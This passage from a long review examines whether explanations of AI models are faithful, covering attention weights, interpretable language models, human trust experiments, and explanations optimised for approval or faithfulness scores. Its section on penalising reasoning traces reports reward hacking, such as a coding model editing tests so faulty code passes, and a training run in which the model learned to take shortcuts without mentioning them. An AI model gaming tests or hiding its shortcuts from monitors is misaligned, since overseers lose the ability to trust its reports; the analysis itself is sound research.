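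They ran four experiments of their own on the two-way classification tasks. First, they trained networks whose attention was fixed to be equal for every word. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention cannot explain a prediction that doesn't depend on it. Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied little for short film sentences but a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less impressive.

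Then they trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. Finally, they gave attention weights from the original and from these adversaries to a simple model that sees each word without its context, to test whether the weights pointed to useful words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right (1 is perfect).

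| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Network with equal attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
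| Simple model, original network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The third row supports Jain and Wallace. Complete networks exist that classify as well as the originals with quite different attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that they could not move it as far as the text-by-text search had suggested. The last two rows support Wiegreffe and Pinter, since the original weights helped the simple model on every task and the adversary's weights usually hurt it. (The weights in the last row came from more extreme adversaries than those in the third. The one for diabetes scored only 0.690 itself, so that comparison is not quite fair.)

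### What survived the exchange

Both sides rejected the strong claim that an attention heatmap shows *the* reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their adversarial models should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a network might be unlikely to produce their altered weights, that several explanations might be valid at once, and that gradients are not the ground truth either.

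Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention isn't arbitrary. But their test with a simple model measures whether the highlighted words are useful to that model, and a word can help it classify a film review even if the original network didn't use that word. Testing an explanation by removing pixels and retraining the network has the same weakness.

Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the disagreement to two assumptions behind faithfulness tests. Jain and Wallace relied mainly on the prediction assumption, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. If models can reach the same predictions through different reasoning, an adversary's unusual attention might accurately describe the adversary without revealing anything about the original model.

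Later work has tended to support a modest view of attention. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith deleted words to see how soon the decision flipped, and found that attention combined with gradients predicted a word's importance better than attention alone. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the average attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed, so attention at that step could not explain the difference.

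Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% while the models were running. This had no effect on the behaviour of two models, mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in a third, and possibly a harmful effect on a fourth. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing without controlling it. However, they confirmed the increase only for words five positions away, while the behaviour they report as unchanged involved distances of 40 to 90.

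### A claim that needs evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the attention debate that a model's inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise". Built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones.

Anyone can verify Rudin's three rules by reading them, so this requirement may seem excessive there. Attention shows why it is needed. The weights were part of the computation, but the further claim that highly weighted words caused the prediction could still be false. A viewer of the bird classifier would make a similar mistake by assuming that two throats matched because of their colour.

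Researchers still make claims of this kind. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) adds a training penalty that shapes where a language model attends, and concludes that there is "no gap between explanation and mechanism" because the attention directly contributes to the prediction. But attention also contributed directly to the predictions of the networks Jain and Wallace studied. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) considers self-explaining networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. It proves that "trivial explanations", which pick out a minimal part of the graph that reveals its class, can have zero faithfulness on some tasks, partly because they may omit other causes of the same prediction.

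### Readable language models

Rudin's proposal is hardest to apply to large language models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, say in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) that interpretable models are preferable when feasible, but that language models "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

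*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models, trained at OpenAI, in which most parameters are zero. In the sparsest, only about one parameter in a thousand is not zero. On 20 simple Python tasks, the part of the model needed for a task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. The part that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

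Gao and colleagues tested these explanations as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. Disabling everything outside the part preserved performance on the task, and disabling the part itself badly damaged it. They also found that one model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, and predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause these mistakes, including in ordinary models of similar ability. But they interpreted only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also expect that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" because the models are so inefficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining parameters can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

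Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, are more optimistic. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters whose internal state passes through a layer of concepts just before the output. The layer has learned labels for more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or a formal tone, and it can also form concepts without labels. The score $\ell_y$ for each possible next word $y$ is an exact sum,

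$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts leave out. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Madsen and colleagues treat inherent interpretability as something that must be demonstrated. The quantities in an explanation must take part in the model's computation and account for a stated share of its output. Changing them in ways the model was trained to handle must have the effect the explanation predicts. The labels must also be accurate, and they can be wrong even when the contributions add up exactly to the output. If a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its contribution is numerically correct, but a reader who sees only "sports" will miss the role of gender.

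Their measure of how much of a prediction the concepts explain also counts unlabeled concepts, so a high score doesn't mean a person can read the reasons. The sum also doesn't explain why a concept became active, which depends on all the layers before it. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models with explicit decision logic of "human-scale complexity", and a model with 33,000 concepts on top of an ordinary deep network does not meet that standard.

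## Do people trust explanations that tell them nothing true about the model?

Most people who get an explanation of a model can't read the model, so they have to judge the explanation by how it sounds. If an explanation with no truth in it reassures them as much as a faithful one, the danger Lipton warned about is a practical one. Research on this question goes back to an experiment about people asking for favours.

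### The photocopier experiment

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a *placebo* reason ("because I have to make copies"), which has the form of a reason but carries no information. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

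| | No reason | Placebo reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, and start to think about its content when agreeing would take some effort.

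Popular accounts tend to leave out the large favours. The statistician Andrew Gelman complains about this in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) and shows how noisy the data are. For small and large favours combined, the placebo raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so the true effect could easily be zero. For small favours alone, the difference is 33 points with a standard error of 14, but this is based on only 15 people per group, with 14 agreeing instead of 9.

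A partial replication by the psychologist Valerie Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that people at copying machines did listen to the reasons they were given. They agreed to a request less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, although Folkes had changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is hard to dispute but gives little basis for prediction.

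### Placebo explanations from an app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the small-favour version with software. They gave 30 people a phone with a meal-planning app and asked them to plan a diet for their mother, who wanted to lose a few kilograms and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

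Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, body mass index and the app's confidence in its recommendation.

Two people in the first group agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the third group. Six people in the third group agreed strongly, compared with three in the placebo group, so the detailed explanations may have had a slight advantage. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did, against the mother's stated preference.

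These groups are tiny. Even if the placebo had made no difference, all four salad choosers would land in the same group by chance about 9% of the time. The placebo also had some content. In the meal plan, it included a promise that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason given is vacuous, but the promise matched what the four people who chose the salad said they wanted, which was the best possible result for the mother. As far as the published description shows, the group without explanations never saw that promise.

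The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so the "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place. Eiband and colleagues therefore compared an empty explanation with a detailed but invented one. That makes the study a poor test of whether people prefer real explanations to placebos, but 19 of 20 people did say they trusted an algorithm that did not exist.

Other placebo studies, as summarized in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), disagree with one another. One found that placebo explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. In another, placebos reduced uncertainty and increased trust only when participants thought a person had written them. In a third, on content moderation, placebos made human moderators' decisions look less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. People may therefore find an empty explanation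 less convincing from a machine than from a person.

*Beyond Satisfaction* also reports that people did better on tests about chess puzzles after explanations they could act on than after placebo explanations. However, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users rated the two kinds as equally satisfying.

### Explanations that give acceptable reasons

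Placebos are rare in practice. An unfaithful explanation usually names specific facts, and the reader's reaction may depend on which ones.

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 41 law students either a bail model that relied on race and gender or one of three explanations of it. They then asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
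|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation that mentions race and gender | 10% |
| Explanation that omits race and gender | 70% |
| Explanation that omits them and cites earlier jail terms and missed court dates | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, and 9.1% is presumably one student out of eleven. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared. Lakkaraju and Bastani had already proved that an explanation can match all of a model's outputs while naming the wrong feature, and people in this study believed explanations of roughly that kind.

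These students read the explanations, looked for the features they objected to, and drew a sensible conclusion from what they found. If the mere presence of an explanation had reassured them, the one that mentioned race and gender would have done so too. Their conclusion was wrong because the model used those features even though the explanation they trusted left them out.

The design may have exaggerated the effect. Earlier in the study, the researchers had asked the students which facts a bail model should and shouldn't use, and race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, so many of the students were probably looking for those two words. They also couldn't question the model. When six other students could explore different explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

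Experts may be especially easy to reassure in this way. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each classifier came with a heatmap and a score between 0 and 1 for how faithful the heatmap was. The researchers invented the heatmaps and the scores, so they could pair a medically sensible heatmap with a very low score, such as 0.05.

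On chest X-rays, the doctors tended to recommend a model if the heatmap highlighted a region that made medical sense, even when the score indicated that the heatmap misdescribed the model. The students tended to go by the score. Han and colleagues then taught only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies. On that task, the students relied on what they knew, and the doctors tended to go by the score. This suggests that the difference comes from knowing the subject rather than from medical training.

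The results for laypeople are weaker, and not all were statistically significant. Han and colleagues kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four images in a task, which someone guessing at random would do one time in sixteen. Laypeople did follow the score, but that is not much reassurance because explanations outside the laboratory seldom come with one.

Doctors who go by medical sense alone would probably accept the false remark about stable vital signs in the pneumonia example.

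### Accepting wrong answers

Trusting a model does no harm when the model is right, so it is more useful to ask whether an explanation helps people develop *appropriate trust*, meaning that they accept the model's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 high school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. Everyone saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, most of them too hard for the participants to solve. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

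One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments on both sides.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong ("false trust") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
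| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

(The paper's figures for precision and recall imply almost the same rates for wrong answers: about 53%, 58%, 52%, 55% and 47%.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust. Their table does not support this claim. False trust, as they measured it, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, which they acknowledge in a footnote.

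This happens because false trust depends on how many right answers people accept, as well as how many wrong ones. The one-sided argument led people to accept a few more wrong answers but many more right ones, so the share of mistakes among accepted answers fell. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People who saw a trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

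Even the modest claim that one-sided arguments persuade people to accept wrong answers is weakly supported. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than roughly 14 points may well be due to chance. The rise from 54% to 58% is well below that, and so is the fall to 47% when people saw both sides.

Participants in the same experiment also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments, at 83%, compared with only 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments to defend answers that R1 had already given, and it had played no part in producing those answers.

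A much larger experiment found that false reasons can make false answers more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people of how much they believed true and false news headlines, before and after hearing from an AI system. Some received only a wrong verdict, and others also received an explanation, which the language model GPT-3 had produced by completing phrases such as "This is false because...". The deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. However, they were false explanations of the news, not of how the system had reached its verdict. The study supports the view that a fluent reason persuades, but doesn't show how people respond to a false account of a model.

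### Explanations that made little difference

Several experiments found that such explanations reassured people much less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants then saw suggestions from a sham AI system, which was right exactly half the time, and could change their guesses. Half the participants also saw what the researchers call *bogus explanations*. To make one, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write a justification around it.

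Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations changed at least one guess to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. Spillner and colleagues say the bogus explanations made people slightly less likely to follow the AI, but the difference is three people and not statistically significant. When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched 8% of the time on average. The better reading is that the explanations had no measurable effect on what people did, though so few people switched that the study could hardly have detected one.

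Self-reported trust showed a different result. On a questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with bogus explanations and −0.55 without them, although only 31 people filled it in. Some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, even though the system supposedly had no audio, only the lyrics, the artist and the country. Nobody pointed this out, and only two people called the explanations implausible.

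Heatmaps may be less persuasive than prose. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) describes a trial in which everyone who received an explanation saw predictions from the same good model, along with that model's real saliency map, a flawed model's map, or a random one. None of the maps, including the false ones, significantly raised or lowered people's accuracy or their trust in the model.

In a larger follow-up to the Eurovision study, explanations did change behaviour. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw the suggestion of an AI system that was right 73% of the time, and then decided again. When the AI's suggestion differed from theirs, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and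 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting the important entries in the student's record had no clear effect.

Text appeared to convince people more than highlighting did, but some of the difference could be due to a change of system between rounds. The groups with highlighting or no explanation took part in the first round, in which the researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance and worked backwards from them to choose the highlighted features. The groups with text or bar charts took part in the second round, which used a real model.

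Across all groups, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Among people with no previous experience of AI who read the written explanations, the figures were 77% and 73%. The explanations persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

### How closely people read

The dropout study also suggests that many participants were not reading the explanations. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, since these participants did about as well on the task as those in a supervised laboratory study. The instruction appeared in a case where the AI agreed with what everyone had already decided. Across the whole study, people spent only about half as long on their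 second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

This is rational enough if the only aim is to get the answer right. But it means readers scrutinize an explanation least when they agree with the model, which is when both might be relying on the same mistake.

People do find some errors when asked to look. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one reasoning trace about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some traces were sound, but the researchers had damaged others by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that wasn't in the picture or the text.

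| Reasoning trace | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most readers noticed a contradiction or an invention in the trace, and trusted the system less when the trace contained one. Most missed omissions, which lowered trust only a little. A confident tone in the trace made readers less likely to report errors, but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

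An unfaithful explanation can mislead just by leaving something out, as the bail explanations left out race. Park and colleagues gave their readers the scenario itself, so a careful person could have noticed the omission. The law students could not have noticed it, however closely they read, because the text of an explanation cannot show that the model also used a feature the text never mentions.

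### When reassurance works

Feedback seems to be the best protection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, one version always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one.

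When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. Conversations about questions on which people were very confident should have revealed that the bad assistant was unreliable, but they did not make people more wary of it.

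Feedback didn't protect everyone. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. Even after making four wrong arguments in a row, each followed by the correct answer, the assistant persuaded 61% of the students. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance. The arguments themselves also mattered, since a conversation persuaded people much more often than a bare statement of the assistant's answer.

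These were arguments about the answer, but the lesson probably also applies to explanations of how a model works. Somebody who gets feedback learns whether a model's answers are right, even if its explanations are worthless. But a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A hospital that sends a patient home may learn the outcome within a week, but it would need many such cases to connect the deaths with asthma.

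Whether people have already committed to an answer may also matter. Participants in the Eurovision study had made their own guesses first and almost never changed them, whereas users of the meal-planning app had no earlier choice to defend. In the dropout study, people who took longer over their first decision were less likely to change it. But committing first also makes people ignore good advice, and participants in the dropout study rejected the AI's correct suggestions about half the time.

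The idea that people will accept any reason has the weakest support. It rests mainly on small studies, such as the photocopier and meal-planning app studies, and later results are mixed. There is better evidence that people trust a model when its explanation gives reasons they approve of. The bail study found a very large effect, though with few participants, and the doctors in the study by Han and colleagues behaved similarly.

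The experiments with hundreds of participants mostly tested other questions, such as whether people believe a false argument or notice a broken one. Spillner and colleagues said in 2023 they planned to compare bogus explanations with faithful ones that sound equally plausible. Their 2025 study was larger but did not make that comparison.

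## What happens when explanations are optimised for approval or for a score?

Lakkaraju and Bastani built their misleading explanations of the bail model on purpose. Lipton warned that such explanations could also appear when nobody means to deceive. This can happen whenever people or training procedures optimise an explanation for a measure that can rise without the explanation becoming more faithful, such as resemblance to human reasons, expert approval, the absence of alarming words, or even a faithfulness score.

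### Imitating human reasons

In the game-playing system by Krening and colleagues that Lipton criticised, the text generator that explains the agent's moves learns from human players' explanations. In the usual form of this training, a program adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \log q_\theta(e_i\mid s_i)$$

where $s_i$ describes a situation in the game, $e_i$ is the explanation a human player gave there, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the generator assigns to that explanation. The loss $L$ falls as the generator gets better at predicting people's words. Nothing in the formula refers to the agent's reasons for acting.

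The agent might have learned to jump at a certain wall because a bug in the game awards points for it. Human players jump there to avoid an enemy, and give that as their reason. The generator will then learn to write "I jumped to avoid the enemy", and the developers will see a low loss and a sensible sentence. If the generator sees only the position in the game, it would give the same explanations for an agent that moves at random. Letting it read the agent's internal numbers would give it the information for a faithful explanation, but training would still reward it only for predicting what a person would have said.

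The problem remains even when the explanation is part of the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examines models in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers generally accept the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably receives nothing else.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a selector trained to imitate human highlights. Its input is a review that describes a film about the history of Iran as interesting but disappointingly short. The selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then highlight "disappointingly", as a person would. The predictor receives "disappointingly" and returns "negative". The explanation looks reasonable to the reader, who has no way to discover that the word "Iran" determined the label.

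That example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also found signs of a related problem in trained systems. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlighted words and had it guess the model's decision. For long film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time with one design and 54% with another. For news articles on four topics, where chance is 25%, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time across three designs.

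The pattern of highlights therefore carried information about the decision that no reader would think to look for. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove the predictor used the pattern. The pattern could have an innocent explanation, for instance if critics tend to put praise and complaints in different parts of a review. But the developers had done nothing to stop the selector from encoding its decision in the highlights, and the usual definition of a faithful highlight does not rule this out.

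### Choosing the explanation that looks right

Approval also affects which explanation methods people adopt. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, about 70% of them in universities, and asked how they had checked that the explanations in a recent project were correct. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they checked | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
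| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the subject | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 8.8% |

The last two rows add up to 23.5%, or eight people, a figure that Moshkovitz and colleagues find alarming. The top row may be more worrying. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge tests plausibility, and would have counted against the true remark about asthma. The five people who assumed that their explanations were correct used much the same standard, only less carefully. (Some of the 15 people in the top row may have used a metric as well.)

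The respondents mostly chose their methods because they were easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. Although 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, 76.5% said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. The methods may have helped, since an explanation can prompt someone to recheck the data and find a real fault. But the sample is small, people who liked explanations may have been more likely to respond, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

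Researchers sometimes report this kind of approval as faithfulness. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) introduces a feature attribution method for models that write or summarise code. In the evaluation, 37 practitioners looked at six examples and judged, among other things, whether the scores accurately reflected each feature's influence on the output. They could not inspect the workings of the model, GPT-4.1-nano, so they could judge only whether the scores agreed with their own understanding of the task. Elsewhere, the paper describes checking this agreement as the purpose of the survey.

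The choice of comparison can also make a method look better than it is. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, complain that most studies compare a new kind of explanation with no explanation. In their own study of a program that taught people chess concepts, they found that most explanations made users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations were any good. A developer who compares a bad method with no explanation will therefore still tend to get an encouraging result.

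A small invented calculation shows what happens when a team tries several methods and keeps the one that experts like best. Give each method a score from 0 to 100 for how well experts like it, and another from 0 to 100 for faithfulness, which the team doesn't know. Suppose that all values are equally likely and that the two scores are unrelated. If the team tries $n$ methods, the average scores of the winner are

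$$\text{liking}=100\times\frac{n}{n+1},\qquad \text{faithfulness}=50$$

| Methods tried | Winner's average liking | Winner's average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 |
| 9 | 90 | 50 |
| 19 | 95 | 50 |

The search has made the explanation far more convincing without changing how faithful it is. A team that used the first method it found would have got an equally faithful explanation, and its experts would have been more suspicious of it.

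The assumption that the two scores are unrelated is plausible, because Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between human highlights and their own test of faithfulness on the one task where they compared them. If the scores had a modest positive correlation, choosing by approval would help a little.

Choosing the explanation method that doctors prefer can also do harm. Suppose each method has an even chance of revealing that the pneumonia network treats asthma as a good sign, and doctors always prefer a method that doesn't reveal it. With one method, the asthma effect stays hidden half the time. With four, it stays hidden unless all four reveal it, so the probability that it stays hidden is $1-(1/2)^4$, or 94%. This assumes the methods are independent. Methods applied to the same network would not be, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 50% unless the methods always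 agreed.

### Penalising the reasoning trace

Developers often train language models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a coding model might edit a test so that its faulty program passes. If the model's reasoning trace mentions the shortcut, developers can see what happened and may be tempted to penalise the model for it.

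The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by taking a shortcut without mentioning it in its trace. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 40% of the time, while a shortcut always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and the model loses 0.8 points if it mentions a shortcut in its trace. Honest work then earns 0.4 points on average and a mentioned shortcut earns 0.2, so the penalty appears to encourage honest work. But an unmentioned shortcut earns the full point, so training will favour it over both.

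*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning trace. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Over the same period, solution features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common.

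If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the ones mentioned in the trace would have fallen from 89 to 80. Because mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only a tenth, much of the 61% drop would reflect a change in vocabulary. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, although they had probably increased.

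There is some evidence that the penalty was responsible. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, presumably from whatever scored the attempts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the result may not carry over to other companies' models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what their traces contain, which might make them stop mentioning hacking sooner. The 36.4% could also be too low, because it includes only the silent shortcuts that Google detected.

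This model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts before training discouraged it from doing so, whereas a generator that imitates human reasons may never have been faithful. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy requires tolerating unwelcome material in reasoning traces, because developers can use a trace to find shortcuts only if the model has no incentive to leave them out.

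### Raising a faithfulness score

Optimising explanations for faithfulness scores instead of approval can also go wrong. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Jennifer Hsia, Danish Pruthi, Aarti Singh and Lipton showed that a developer could greatly raise an explanation method's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the model's predictions for ordinary texts or the explanations of those predictions. (Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it.)

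The table shows comprehensiveness scores for a model that classifies film reviews. The model's F1 score was 92.4 out of 100 throughout.

| Explanation method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After optimisation, random words scored higher than any real method had before optimisation. Anyone who compared published scores without knowing this would conclude that highlighting random words explains the model better than LIME does.

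This is possible because of what the scores measure. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency in the original definitions, so one can combine them by subtracting the second from the first:

$$[m(x)_j-m(x\backslash r)_j]-[m(x)_j-m(r)_j]=m(r)_j-m(x\backslash r)_j$$

The model's output for the whole text, $m(x)_j$, cancels out of the combined score, leaving the difference between its outputs for two fragments, the highlighted words and the rest. A user would normally submit neither fragment, so the score can change a great deal without any change that a user would see. The maximum score is 1, and the average for the four methods in the table rose from 0.14 to 0.78.

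Hsia and colleagues inflated the scores deliberately to show it was possible, and they do not report that anyone has done it to win a comparison. Milder inflation could easily happen by accident. A team that trains many versions of a model and keeps the one whose explanations have the highest comprehensiveness may end up with one that merely reacts strongly to broken sentences. A team could also get a better score without changing anything, by trying several of the tests that Shanklin and colleagues found to disagree and reporting the most favourable result.

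Hsia and colleagues then inflated the scores of EVAL-X too. EVAL-X is designed partly to catch explanations that give away the model's answer in code instead of providing evidence for it, as the positions of the highlighted words might have done, yet they used exactly this kind of explanation to inflate its scores. They do not rule out a good measure, and they draw a comparison with differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data that researchers arrived at after years of other proposals.

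### Is plausibility a legitimate goal?

Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem as well as a technical one. A plausible explanation convinces people whether or not the model is right. A developer who makes explanations more plausible without making them more faithful therefore makes the model's mistakes harder for people to notice, even if the developer doesn't know which outputs are wrong. In their earlier paper, they had already called it harmful to conflate plausibility and faithfulness.

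A natural reply is that explanations are for people, so a faithful one that nobody can follow is useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that explanations are valuable only if users can understand them and act on them. Of their respondents, 44.1% had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users. A developer who ignored readers altogether would not be acting more ethically.

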